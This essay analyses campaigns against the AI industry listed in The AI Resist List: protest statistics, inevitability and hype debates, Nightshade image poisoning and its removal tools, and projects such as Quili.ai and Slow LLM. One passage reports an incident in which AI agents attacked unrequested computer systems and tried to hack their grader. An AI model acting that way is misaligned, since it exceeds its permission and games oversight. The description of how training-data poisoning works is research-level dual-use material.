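Chenoweth's update covers 628 campaigns from 1900 to 2019, of which 565 had ended. Overall success rates barely changed, at 51 per cent for nonviolent campaigns and 26 per cent for violent ones. But from 2010 to 2019, fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, down from as many as 65 per cent in the 1990s. The success rate for violent campaigns fell even lower, to 8 per cent.

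Governments have learned to infiltrate and divide movements, but Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements themselves. At its peak, the average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7 per cent of a country's population in the 1990s but only 1.3 per cent after 2010. Campaigns also came to depend too much on mass demonstrations and neglected general strikes and other forms of noncooperation that disrupt a regime more directly.

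Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab is even bleaker, reporting that about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010. Its figure covers a narrower group of movements than Chenoweth's data, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Either way, the original study's 53 per cent is a poor guide to the chances of a campaign starting now.

A study by Jonathan Pinckney and Claire Trilling, whose abstract Commons Library reproduces, examined how pillars shift in a random sample of periods when democracies were becoming less democratic. Campaigns against this decline succeeded less often than campaigns against established autocracies. Quiet diplomacy and relationship-building worked best for changing the loyalties of people inside a pillar, and noncooperation was especially effective once those people had changed sides.

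This finding is awkward for a public catalogue, because an engineer who persuades a few colleagues over several months to turn down a project may do more than a well-publicised stunt. That engineer would also have good reason not to want an entry. Public actions can still help by showing such engineers that others share their doubts.

### Do companies depend on consent in the same way?

Sharp applied his theory beyond governments. He wrote that the opponent is frequently "a non-state body that is backed by the State apparatus", a description Hao would readily apply to OpenAI. He also thought that every hierarchical institution depends on the people below it. The AI Resist List therefore uses the theory in a way he allowed for.

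The statistics are harder to apply to companies. Stephan and Chenoweth left out major social and economic campaigns, including the American civil rights movement, so their success rates don't cover attempts to change a company's behaviour. Campaigns against companies often demand much less than the fall of a government, which should make them easier to win. But in Stephan and Chenoweth's account, one of the main advantages of nonviolence is that violent repression backfires, and AI companies seldom use violence against their critics. They can sue, dismiss or ignore them instead, and ignoring them rarely provokes mass protest.

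A company can also replace the people it depends on, whereas a dictator is more or less stuck with the country's population. A company can move data labelling from Kenya to another country, build in a different county or look for customers elsewhere. Whether a refusal works often depends on how quickly the company can do this.

Suppose data labellers strike for $400,000 in back pay, and the strike costs the company $50,000 a week. If the company can move the work abroad in three weeks, holding out costs $150,000, ignoring the cost of the move, so it has little reason to pay. If it needs twelve weeks to find and train a new workforce, holding out costs $600,000 and paying is cheaper, even though the workers are no more numerous, angry or determined than in the first case.

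Companies are more vulnerable than governments in other respects. A customer can cancel a subscription without risking prison. Investors can put their money elsewhere, and a company spending heavily on data centers needs their continued funding. It also needs permits from public authorities it does not control. A dictator can often overrule a town council, but a company has to persuade it, sue it, or get a higher level of government to step in.

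Some historical evidence supports putting pressure on businesses. A Just Security article credits sit-ins, walk-outs and consumer boycotts by civil rights groups and unions with weakening important pillars of racial rule in the American South. In South Africa, Chenoweth notes, many white business owners voiced support for the anti-apartheid movement after waves of strikes, boycotts and international sanctions. Businesses in these cases were mostly pillars of a political system, so the cases show that economic pressure can move companies when campaigners want political change. They are weaker evidence on whether it can make a company abandon its main line of business.

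The United Farm Workers' campaign, which Commons Library lists as an example, did target companies. California grape growers signed contracts with the union in 1970 after a five-year strike and a national consumer boycott. The growers hired other workers, but they couldn't move their vineyards, and the boycott reached the shops where their grapes were sold. The union won better terms for workers but left the industry in place, a more modest result than many of the AI industry's critics want.

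Divestment, in which investors sell their holdings for moral or political reasons, works less directly than a boycott. When a pension fund sells its shares in an AI company, another investor buys them, and the company loses no cash. The company suffers only if enough investors stay away to make raising new money more expensive. That could matter for companies that need outside money to build, but a few funds acting alone would probably make no noticeable difference. The South African case can't show how much divestment achieves by itself, because investors, consumers, workers and governments were all applying pressure in the same period.

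Defenders of the pillars can reply that a supplier is harder to replace when several groups refuse at once. If data workers in Kenya, the Philippines and Venezuela make similar demands, moving the work between those countries saves the company less. The same applies to counties that consult one another about data centers. A catalogue could help by putting groups on different continents in touch, or at least making them aware of one another, which a purely local campaign could not do.

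The reply is convincing where suppliers are few, organised and slow to replace, as specialist engineers and owners of suitable building sites often are. It is much less convincing for individual users, or for people whose writing is already in a training set. A company that has copied a novel no longer needs the novelist's cooperation, so the novelist has little to withhold and is better off seeking compensation or a change in the law.

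## Disputing inevitability and hype

Narrative comes first among the list's nine pillars, and the other eight partly depend on it. A council is less likely to refuse a data center if its members think the next county will take it. A school may buy a chatbot it has doubts about if the head teacher thinks pupils will use one anyway. The AI Resist List says that countering the companies' myths "diminishes the empire's influence". Hauptfleisch finds the same idea in the last chapter of Hao's book, where Hao argues that the AI empire will crumble when citizens resist in the areas of knowledge, resources and influence. Influence here means the story the industry tells about itself, and Hauptfleisch calls destroying that story "the first crucial step".

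### The case for inevitability

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Andreessen (2023) wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented if it had not been delayed "a form of murder". He described markets and technology as a "techno-capital machine" that "never ends, but instead spirals continuously upward".

Molnar quotes two statements from 2025 alongside his. Altman described AI as "the next step in a long unfolding exponential curve of technological progress". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, predicted that OpenAI would become "the world's next multitrillion-dollar hyperscale company".

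None of the three gives much reason to think the outcome is fixed. Andreessen writes that AI can save lives "if we let it" and calls for "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", which would be unnecessary if development could not slow down. His argument is that slowing AI would be wrong. Huang's remark is a forecast about one company. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports that he told CBS News in September 2026 that the United States should move "as fast as we can". That advice only makes sense if the country could choose a different speed.

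The argument for inevitability is much stronger when it rests on competition. A company that slows down loses customers, investors and staff to rivals that don't, and a country that slows down may let a hostile one get the technology first. The technology arrives anyway, and whoever held back has less say in how people use it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, accepts part of this. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

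Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each choose whether to race or slow down, and each scores the possible results from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The scores are invented, but their order is the one the competition argument requires.

| | Company B slows down | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| Company A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
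| Company A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Racing is better for A either way, and the same goes for B, so both race and get 2 each. They would have got 3 each if both had slowed down.

The example supports the claim that one company achieves little by holding back alone. It doesn't show that the race is beyond anyone's control, because an outsider can change the scores. If a government fines any company that races, and the fine lowers its score by 2 points, A gets only 2 by racing against a slower rival and 0 by racing against a fast one. Slowing down is now better in both cases. But it is difficult for the government to detect racing and punish every company that does it, including those in other countries.

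### The list's answer

The AI Resist List replies that "nothing about the current trajectory of AI development is inevitable", because it resulted from "thousands of subjective decisions of a tiny elite". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks technology develops by itself. It is a weaker answer to the competition argument, under which people do make the decisions but no single participant can stop AI development by quitting.

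*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) gives a better reply. Karpf agrees that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, but his reason is that new technologies develop where the money is, and regulation changes where that is. In the example above, he would change the scores. Voters and campaigners can matter even if they persuade no executives, as long as they persuade a legislature.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a precedent for doing this between countries. Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer while the science was still developing, then amended the rules as scientific panels reported back. Luccioni and LaCroix use it to show that law can keep up with a changing subject. The protocol also shows that states can agree to restrain their own industries. AI is a harder case because governments expect military and economic advantages from it that they did not expect from refrigerants.

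The industry's own leaders have since weakened the claim of inevitability. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. It proposed outside evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the leaders of some of the other largest AI companies joined the call within two days. Karpf names Altman and Elon Musk among those who responded favourably. These leaders may never slow down, but they can't call for a slower pace and also maintain that the pace is outside human control.

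### Four attempts to change the story

"Microslop" is a nickname for Microsoft that users spread in 2025 to mock the low-quality output, or "slop", of the AI features in its products. In January 2026 the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published a blog post asking people to move past talk of slop, according to Techdirt's *Microsoft Locks Down Discord Server*. Users kept using the nickname, and by March it had reached the official Discord chat server for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

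Windows Latest's *Microsoft gets tired of Microslop, bans the word on its Discord* (2026) reports that moderators had set up a filter blocking any message that contained "Microslop". After Windows Latest publicised this, users flocked to the server to test the filter and found that "Microsl0p", with a zero, got through. Microsoft then restricted posting and hid the message history. A spokesperson blamed spammers who had been flooding the server with long blocks of text, and said the filters were temporary.

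Microsoft then locked down the server temporarily. The list's entry overstates this by saying that Microsoft shut the server down, and Molnar writes that it did so "entirely". PC Gamer's *Microsoft banned the word 'Microslop' in its Copilot Discord server* reports that its writer logged in soon after the lockdown and found people posting freely, many of them about Microslop. The magazine article *Microslop* (2026) adds that Microsoft lifted the ban on the word, tightened its moderation and kept investing heavily in Copilot.

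The joke spread because Microsoft reacted to it. Technology sites covered the company's filter on an obscure server, and more people learned the word from the coverage. Someone has since made a browser extension that replaces every mention of Microsoft with the nickname, and a website collects examples of AI-generated content making products worse.

There is much less evidence that Microsoft changed its products because of the joke. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Discord Shut* mentions reports that the company was scaling back the Copilot rollout and Recall, a Windows feature that records what users do. But Windows Latest's story about the ban already mentions an announced plan to reduce AI in Windows 11, so the row over the ban can't explain that plan. The months of complaints behind the nickname may have contributed to it.

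Better Images of AI works more slowly, by offering picture editors a free library of images that show AI systems and the people behind them more accurately. Editors often illustrate articles about AI with a glowing robot brain or a blue orb, which suggests a mysterious mind and hides the people and machinery involved. The library's organisers expect better pictures to matter because readers see the picture before the text. The images would also be useful to protesters, since Luccioni and LaCroix found killer robots, some resembling the Terminator, on posters at anti-AI demonstrations.

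Memetivism is a series of workshops for public and private institutions in which people make memes about the environmental effects of the AI industry. The organisers add the memes to an online collection. Participants have to learn something about water use before they can joke about it, and a funny picture may reach people who would never open a report. But a meme has no room to explain the one number it can fit. Luccioni and LaCroix note that the same inaccurate figures on AI's environmental impact already circulate widely because companies disclose so little, and that this polarises the debate.

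AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions, invites anyone to report an injustice that an algorithm helped to cause. When a system wrongly refuses someone a flat or a benefit, that person usually sees only their own case. If forty people describe similar refusals by the same system, a journalist or lawyer has a pattern to investigate. The reports can't show how often the system fails, because people it treated well have no reason to submit one.

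Of the four projects, only Microslop has a documented effect on a company, which was a week of embarrassment. The list gives no results for the other three, such as how many newspapers use the image library or whether a report to AlgorithmWatch has led to a correction. This doesn't mean they have failed, because changes in how people talk are slow and hard to trace to one project. For the same reason, it would be easy to overrate the projects.

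### Two claims in one

The AI Resist List argues against inevitability and also accuses the companies of hype about what AI is, what it can do and the resources it requires. The claim that people can change AI's direction doesn't depend on the claim that AI does less than its sellers pretend, or vice versa. Nuclear weapons do exactly what their designers promised, and governments have still negotiated limits on them. A useless product can be very hard to stop if enough powerful people have invested in it.

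Combining the two claims is risky for the list, and the risk grows as AI products improve. Someone who reads in the list that AI is mostly hype, and then watches a chatbot do a week's work in an afternoon, may decide that the list is wrong about everything else too.

The AI industry says its systems are improving quickly. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mostly because AI was getting better at building its own successors. In November he added that AI was surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain". Because he sells AI, there is reason to look for other evidence.

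The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which published Ruth and Meyers's introduction to the list, holds that rigorous research is a better source of information about AI than industry leaders. That is a sensible rule, and it applies to sceptics too. Anyone who says that AI can't do something needs evidence about current products, because results from a year or two ago may no longer hold.

People can easily read too much into a test of ability, though. Luccioni and LaCroix compare such tests to IQ tests. An IQ test sets tasks that stand in for skills such as verbal ability and working memory, and those skills stand in for intelligence, which nobody can observe directly. Each step can go wrong. A program that does well on a task people associate with intelligence has shown that it can do that task, but not necessarily that it has the broader ability.

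The same caution applies to failures. A chatbot that fails a simple puzzle may still write good computer code, so one mistake doesn't show that the whole product is a fraud.

### Which charges of hype survive

Some AI products are useful, despite claims that none are. Luccioni and LaCroix, who are critical of the industry, accept that coding assistants and transcription tools can make some professional tasks more efficient. Even Windows Latest, in its story about the Microslop ban, calls some of Copilot's features "genuinely useful", such as finding a phone number in someone's contacts or email. Critics are right, though, that companies generalise too freely from such cases. As Luccioni and LaCroix point out, a good transcription tool is no evidence that "AI" as a whole will improve a workplace.

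Confident predictions with dates attached also deserve suspicion. *黄仁勋发声*, by 龙玥 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports on a speech at a 2026 technology summit in which Huang listed several that he said had failed. They included predictions that AI would fully replace radiologists within five years and that half of entry-level jobs would disappear within six to nine months. Huang sells the chips that AI runs on and wants the public to stop worrying, so he picked forecasts that were too alarming, but the deadlines were missed regardless of his motives.

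Claims about productivity are harder to judge. Luccioni and LaCroix cite surveys in which managers thought AI had made their staff more productive, while the staff reported longer hours and no such gain. They also cite an experiment from early 2025 in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them 24 per cent faster but took 19 per cent longer. That slowdown is a poor guide to the tools of late 2026, which are far better, but the gap between expectation and result still shows that people can badly misjudge how much a tool is helping them. A company's impression that AI has raised output is therefore weak evidence, and weaker still when the company is using it to explain layoffs.

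The industry's promises about the climate are the clearest surviving case. Huang said in a 2026 interview that the world would burn much more fossil fuel over the next four or five years, but that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix reply that "AI" here covers two kinds of software. The programs that help most with climate modelling, new materials and monitoring wildlife are mostly small predictive models. The large language models behind the data center boom use vastly more energy and have so far shown little benefit for the climate, so they argue that the smaller models' benefits can't justify the large models' emissions.

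The makers' remaining target is hype about what companies need to build AI, and that hype is only partly justified. Large models have become far more capable since 2022, so the companies have some grounds for saying that scale helps, but that doesn't mean every task needs a large model. Luccioni and LaCroix give the example of detecting breast cancer in medical images, which researchers have done both with large language models and with a small, older type of program that costs very little to run.

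### Does protest against "AI" help the companies?

Luccioni and LaCroix think much of the opposition to AI backfires. They argue that the word "AI" can refer to a method, a single model, an app, a whole industry or a machine that exists only in films, and that speakers switch between these meanings without noticing. No definition covers all of these things, and they have no common essence. But the word still carries prestige and suggests intelligence and independence wherever people use it.

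A protester who denounces "AI" seems to be denouncing one powerful thing with a will of its own. AI companies describe their products in much the same way when they raise money. By this reasoning, the public's fear of AI shows that it is immensely powerful, so investors should want a share of it. The companies also escape some blame, because people hold the machine responsible for its owners' decisions.

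Luccioni and LaCroix compare this to a moral panic, the sociologist Stanley Cohen's term for an outbreak of public fear out of proportion to the threat. In Cohen's account, newspapers and politicians usually cast a marginal group as the villain. With AI, the alarm comes largely from the people who make it. They warn that AI could destroy civilisation, which "implicitly certifies its immense power". They then ask for money, electricity and looser environmental rules so they can build it before China does.

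This paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether protest raises a company's value or influence. Some of its examples suggest the opposite. Luccioni and LaCroix note that San Francisco, the state of New York and Thailand have temporarily halted data center construction amid public opposition and strain on resources. Developers who can't build gain nothing when protest makes their technology seem impressive. The argument works better as a warning about protests against "AI" in general, where protesters don't ask officials for anything specific they could grant, such as refusing a permit.

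The definition on the list's home page mostly avoids this problem because it singles out large generative systems and the companies behind them. "Microslop" is even more specific, naming one company and its bad products. Better Images of AI addresses the confusion directly by replacing robot images with pictures of real systems and people.

The wording elsewhere on the site is looser. The introduction includes the question "What can I do to resist AI?", and one of the suggested actions is to document "when AI fails". AlgorithmWatch's form comes under that heading, although an unfair decision about a benefit may come from a simple scoring formula that is nothing like ChatGPT. Visitors who read only the headings will think of AI as a single, all-purpose technology, even though the first paragraph carefully separates it into different kinds. The makers could fix this by naming the kind of system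 in each entry, as Luccioni and LaCroix recommend. Hauptfleisch would go further and drop the focus on a particular technology, because he thinks a movement has to take on the whole industry.

### Present harms and loss of control

Critics of the AI companies disagree sharply about what the danger is. One group worries about harms already happening, such as pollution, low pay, surveillance and the use of people's work without permission. The other fears that companies will lose control of very capable systems, which could then cause a catastrophe or even human extinction. The list's home page focuses on the first group's concerns. It mentions data, land, energy, labor and water, but not extinction.

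Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, speak for the first group and recommend Hao's book. They quote *The AI Con*, in which Bender and Hanna describe "Doomers" and "Boosters" as "two sides of the same coin". According to the book, both think that AI is inevitable, will be autonomous and powerful, and will turn out well if people make the right choices. The book calls the evidence for the doomers' scenarios "thin", or even "nonexistent". The newsletter warns that politicians who repeat these fears are falling for the industry's own story.

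Luccioni and LaCroix add that debating fears such as a future machine escaping takes up attention that a parliament could give to who owns the data or who gets the water. The remedies may also favour the largest companies, because OpenAI can afford an expensive licensing process more easily than a start-up can.

Amodei's September essay contains a reply to these critics, though he wrote it to argue for slowing down, not to answer them. He says people have already accused him of hype and "doomerism" for warning about risks. His main evidence is a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. By his account, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was minimal.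 Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Luccioni and LaCroix discuss the same incident as a failure of corporate security, and object that talk of "rogue" agents turned it into a quirk of the machine. Both descriptions can be true, since a company can be to blame for poor security while its agents are still dangerous. The incident is some evidence that AI agents can do serious things their makers never intended, so "nonexistent" is too strong a word for that evidence. It is much weaker evidence for extinction, and Amodei's 6 to 12 months is one man's forecast about systems that did not yet exist.

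The comparison with a coin is partly right about him. He thinks AI will be extremely powerful, and he rules out stopping. But he also writes that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and by the societies that govern it, a view close to that of The AI Resist List.

The idea that fear of extinction serves the industry has also become harder to defend, because the industry is divided. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang called such fears a "distraction" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*), which is almost exactly what the present-harm critics call them. He put the chance of an AI doomsday at zero and suggested that people warning of it had ulterior motives (Hong, 2026, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*). Only weeks earlier, he had said companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang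 said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). President Trump phoned in during Huang's summit appearance, called the whole thing a hoax and praised data centers for making states rich.

One executive may profit from frightening people and another from reassuring them, but neither motive shows whether the danger is real. The claim about attention is also untested, and it fits poorly with the events of 2026, when talk of catastrophe and local opposition to data centers both grew.

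Karpf takes the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, seriously but doesn't trust him. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". He is especially sceptical of the plan to put outside evaluators inside the company. Bank supervisors work inside banks because the law requires it. Without such a law, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. Amodei's November essay partly meets this objection by proposing legislation that would require evaluators, testing and limits on how far AI can improve itself. Karpf also objects that companies shouldn't design the rules that will govern them, and that objection still applies.

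Both groups of critics could support laws of this kind, but they start from different positions in the argument about competition. If racing could destroy the racers, the worst result for company A is that both companies race. If their scores in that box drop from 2 to 0, A does better to slow down when B races, even without government involvement. Low wages in Nairobi or a dry well in Chile don't change the companies' scores, because other people suffer the harm. Critics of present harms need a strike, a court or a regulator to make the companies bear some of the consequences.

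## Withholding data, refusing products and building alternatives

Most people can't strike against an AI company or vote on its planning application, but the companies still want their pictures, text and recordings for training, and want them to use the finished products. The data and adoption pillars are about withholding that data and refusing those products, and the Possible Futures are about what people could use or build instead.

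### Pictures that mislead a model

The best-known tool for withholding pictures is Nightshade, a free program from the University of Chicago that artists can run on their images before posting them. The altered images look normal to people, but an image generator trained on enough of them learns the wrong meaning for a word. Artists therefore don't have to prevent copying for Nightshade to work.

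An image generator learns from pictures with captions. It turns each picture into a set of numbers, called features, that record what the picture shows, and learns which features go with which words. To corrupt what a model learns about the word "dog", Nightshade starts with a picture of a dog, x, and a typical picture of something else, a, such as a cat. It then searches for a small change to the dog picture's pixels, δ, that brings F(x + δ) as close as possible to F(a), where F is the part of a model that computes features. A limit on the size of δ keeps people from noticing the change. The artist posts the result with the caption "dog", which looks correct to a person, but a model trained on it gets features close to those of a cat paired with the word "dog".

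Attacks of this kind, known as data poisoning, had seemed hopeless against large image generators because they typically needed poisoned samples amounting to nearly 20 per cent of the training set, or almost 200 million pictures for a model trained on a billion. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, pointed out that only a tiny share of the pictures show any one thing, so an attack on a single word has far fewer clean pictures to outweigh. They trained one generator from scratch and gave three existing ones further training on a mixture of clean and poisoned pictures. Fewer than 100 poisoned pictures could corrupt the images that Stable Diffusion XL, a leading open model at the time, produced for a word. The damage also spread to related words, so an attack on "dog" affected "puppy" too.

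The researchers tried several defences, including a filter for pictures that fit their captions badly, and none reliably stopped the attack. They proposed Nightshade as a last resort against companies that ignore artists' requests not to train on their work. Paying for licensed pictures starts to look cheaper if unlicensed ones might ruin a model. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in five days, but downloads don't show how many poisoned pictures reached a training set. The researchers ran their experiments on models they had trained themselves, so the results show what poisoning can do but don't show that it made any company's product worse.

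Two years later, *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presented a much better defence. It trains a neural network to reconstruct only the pattern that a tool like Nightshade adds to a picture. If the reconstruction contains enough information to suggest a real pattern, the program flags the picture and subtracts the pattern, which leaves something close to the original. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that this works because the changes such tools make are more regular than the pictures they alter.

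LightShed detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98 per cent accuracy, according to the University of Cambridge. If it missed 2 poisoned pictures in every 10,000, artists would have to post about 500,000 poisoned pictures of dogs for 100 to get through. The true number could be quite different, because the accuracy figure also includes mistakes on ordinary pictures. LightShed was also trained on publicly available Nightshade examples, so a new version of Nightshade might evade it for a while.

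LightShed's ability to clean poisoned pictures matters more than its ability to detect them, because cleaning lets a company train on the pictures against the artists' wishes. A company that detects a poisoned picture and discards it has done what the artist asked.

Removing protection from images has since become easier. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with a short instruction such as "Denoise the image". This removed the protection in eight case studies covering six schemes, and it worked better than attacks built for the purpose, including LightShed. Stronger editing models removed the protection more effectively. The team also tried to design protections that would survive the method, but failed.

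The eight cases covered watermarks, protection against deepfakes and attempts to stop a model from copying an artist's style. None involved poisoning, so they are indirect evidence about Nightshade. But all six schemes use small changes to a picture, as Nightshade does, and nothing in the method was specific to any of them. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) found similar results for protections against AI editing. These protections badly disrupted the editing software, but it worked again once someone cleaned the pictures.

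Researchers are still building new protections, such as *I2V-DETACH* (October 2026), which is meant to stop people turning a still picture into a video without permission. It held up better than earlier protections against JPEG compression, added noise and two cleaning programs. The tests did not include the general-purpose editors that Pleimling and colleagues used, which are now harder to withstand.

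Artists protect a picture once, when they post it, but a company can copy it now and remove the protection years later with newer tools. Better protective software may not fix this disadvantage. Before the same Chicago laboratory released Nightshade, its paper *Glaze* (2023), which describes an earlier program for hiding an artist's style, warned that a future countermeasure might overcome any protection and expose work that had been safe.

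Nightshade can still raise a company's costs. Nobody can tell by eye which pictures are poisoned, so a careful company has to check all of them, including the great majority that are unaltered. But companies already filter their training data, and one more filter costs little compared with training. As of late 2026, Nightshade is better understood as a nuisance and a public objection than as a way to stop a determined company from using a picture.

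### The day a Chilean town replaced a chatbot

On 31 January 2026, residents of Quilicura, on the edge of Santiago, spent 12 hours answering questions that strangers typed into Quili.ai, a website made to look like a chatbot. Quilicura has many data centers, and the organisers wanted people elsewhere to think about the water the centers use. The Associated Press article *A chatbot entirely powered by humans, not artificial intelligence?* reports that about 50 volunteers took turns on laptops in a community centre. Someone who asked for a sloth playing in the snow got a pencil drawing about ten minutes later. Volunteers quickly explained how to make sopaipillas, a Chilean fried pastry, and when they didn't know an answer, they walked around the room looking for someone who did.

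Fundación Avina and Corporación NGEN's *QUILI.AI*, the page the organisers published afterwards, reports more than 25,000 answered prompts and users in 68 countries. To reach that total, 50 people would each have had to answer 500 prompts, one every 86 seconds for 12 hours. Noticias Ambientales' *A Chilean town replaces artificial intelligence for a day* puts the average conversation at 12 minutes 40 seconds. At that length, 50 people handling one conversation at a time could complete about 2,800, so the total is possible if each conversation contained around nine prompts and nobody took a break. However, the volunteers worked in shifts, and some requests took much longer.

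The figure of 25,000 prompts seems likely to include some that nobody had time to answer. *Quili.ai*, a page by Tombras, the advertising agency that worked on the campaign, describes the prompts as "received" and gives the number of countries as 78.

Tombras says the day saved 12,500 litres of water, or half a litre per prompt. That assumes every visitor would otherwise have asked a real chatbot the same question, but many surely came only because people were answering. Even if the figure is right, Google's data center in Quilicura uses that much water in about four minutes, based on the 50 litres a second reported by the San Juan Daily Star.

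The effect on demand for chatbots was also tiny. By OpenAI's count, people were sending ChatGPT around 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025, or about 29,000 a second. That is more each second than Quili.ai received in 12 hours, and ChatGPT's use has grown since then.

Lorena Antiman of Corporación NGEN told Associated Press that she wanted Quili.ai to make people think about "casual prompting" and recognise that some questions don't need an instant answer. She said the project did not reject the "incredibly valuable" uses of AI. The organisers never expected to take business from OpenAI. Given Antiman's aim, the project should be judged on how many people changed their habits, which nobody appears to have measured.

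The organisers instead report "reach", an advertising term for the number of people who might have seen the story, including those who scrolled past a headline. They give 71.6 million for one day and more than a billion in total, while Tombras gives 76.1 million for the day. Two of the articles they display, from Forbes Argentina and the newspaper Clarín, ran in sections for sponsored content. The Associated Press report is better evidence that the campaign interested people who had no stake in it.

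### A plugin that makes chatbots slow

Sam Lavigne, an American artist, made Slow LLM after seeing how heavily some of his students and acquaintances relied on chatbots for basic tasks. Web pages use a browser function called "fetch" to request data from a server. Slow LLM replaces it with a version that delivers the chatbot's answer extremely slowly, as 404 Media's *This Web Tool Sabotages AI Chatbots By Making Them Really, Really Slow* explains. The chatbot appears slow, but the delay is on the user's own computer.

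The browser version slows down ChatGPT and Claude. A second version also slows down Gemini and Grok, and affects everyone on a home, school or office network. To use it, the person who runs the network changes a setting so that Lavigne's server looks up web addresses for every device. Lavigne advises against trusting a stranger's server in this way and recommends that people run their own copy of his code.

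Slow LLM costs the companies almost nothing. In the browser version, the company's servers still generate each answer, and a subscriber still pays for it. The company loses only if the user gets annoyed enough to leave. Very few people seem to have tried the tool. The Firefox version, listed as Lavigne's *SLOW LLM* (2026), had three users and no reviews in August 2026. The Chrome version may have more users, but Lavigne told 404 Media that he had not heard of anyone getting the tool running on a work or school network.

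He also said he had used Claude to write some of the code, until the program began to work and slowed Claude down so much that he had to finish alone. He thinks people forget how to do things when a machine removes all the difficulty. He isn't calling for everyone to give up chatbots, but he hopes a delay will make people consider whether they need one.

That could work for someone who installs the plugin on purpose, much as some people set a timer on their social media. It makes less sense when someone else installs it, which Lavigne half-jokingly encourages by suggesting "the computer of a loved one". A person who doesn't know about the plugin will probably blame the internet connection or try another chatbot, and so hasn't refused anything. The prank also fits poorly in a catalogue whose makers took such care over consent.

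### Leaving the platforms in company

Digital Independence Day and South Island School address a more ordinary obstacle, the trouble of leaving a large platform. People keep their photographs and contacts there, they are used to it, and the replacement is unfamiliar. At monthly workshops in Germany and elsewhere, people get help with the move and can learn about the use of AI in public life. The AI Resist List places the movement under "Call out the Hype", but leaving a platform is a way of refusing a product, which fits more naturally under adoption.

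Students and teachers at the Hong Kong school are trying out Pixelfed, an open-source alternative to Instagram, according to Ruth and Meyers. A photo-sharing service is useless to one student whose friends are all elsewhere, but it works well enough for a class that agrees to switch together. The trial concerns data as much as adoption, since Pixelfed is not a chatbot and photographs on Instagram can become training material for its owner, Meta.

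Neither entry includes results. The list does not give the number of people who have attended a workshop or stayed off the platforms afterwards. Ruth and Meyers describe the school as "trialing" the alternatives, so it may still switch back. The school belongs to the English Schools Foundation, which South Island School calls the largest English-medium international school organisation in Hong Kong. If the foundation adopted the policy at all its schools, a supplier would be more likely to notice.

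### Do small refusals reduce demand?

If 10,000 people cancel a $20-a-month chatbot subscription, the company loses $2.4 million a year, which is negligible for a business with billions in revenue. If the same people were using the free version, the company might even save money in the short term when they left, because each answer takes computing power. It would lose possible future subscribers and whatever it learned from their conversations, but no executive would change course because of that.

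An organisation can cancel AI subscriptions for thousands of people at once. If a hypothetical university pays $5 a month for each of 40,000 students and staff, a few people on a committee can end $2.4 million in annual spending by deciding not to renew. Campaigners should therefore care who their audience is, because reaching one purchasing committee that already has doubts may help a campaign more than amusing a hundred thousand strangers.

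These refusals matter mainly as persuasion, and some persuade better than others. Quili.ai gave journalists a good story with real people and a clear link between a user's question and a place. Slow LLM makes a similar point to far fewer people, although an article about the plugin can reach readers who would never install it. The workshops reach the fewest people at a time but teach them a practical skill, and someone who has moved their own photographs is better placed to persuade a school or an employer than someone who has only seen a headline.

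This kind of persuasion has to compete with the usefulness of the products. People who save an hour a day with a chatbot will not give it up because of a drawing of a sloth. They might stop asking it trivial questions, which is all Antiman asked, but even that is hard to keep up when the next question is free to the user.

### Te Hiku Media's speech recognition

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, had decades of recordings in te reo Māori, many of them of elders who grew up speaking the language. It wanted transcripts so that learners could search the recordings, but few people were fluent enough to transcribe so many by hand. A computer could do it, but only after being trained on many hours of recordings matched with the correct text.

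In 2018 Te Hiku asked the community for those recordings, explaining what it was building and running a competition in which people read sentences aloud through a website. Hao reported in MIT Technology Review in 2022 that roughly 2,500 people made about 200,000 recordings in ten days, totalling 310 hours. That was enough to build a first speech recogniser that was 86 per cent accurate. Te Hiku needed far less audio than a large company might have collected from the internet without asking anyone, because each recording came with its text and fluent speakers wanted the project to succeed.

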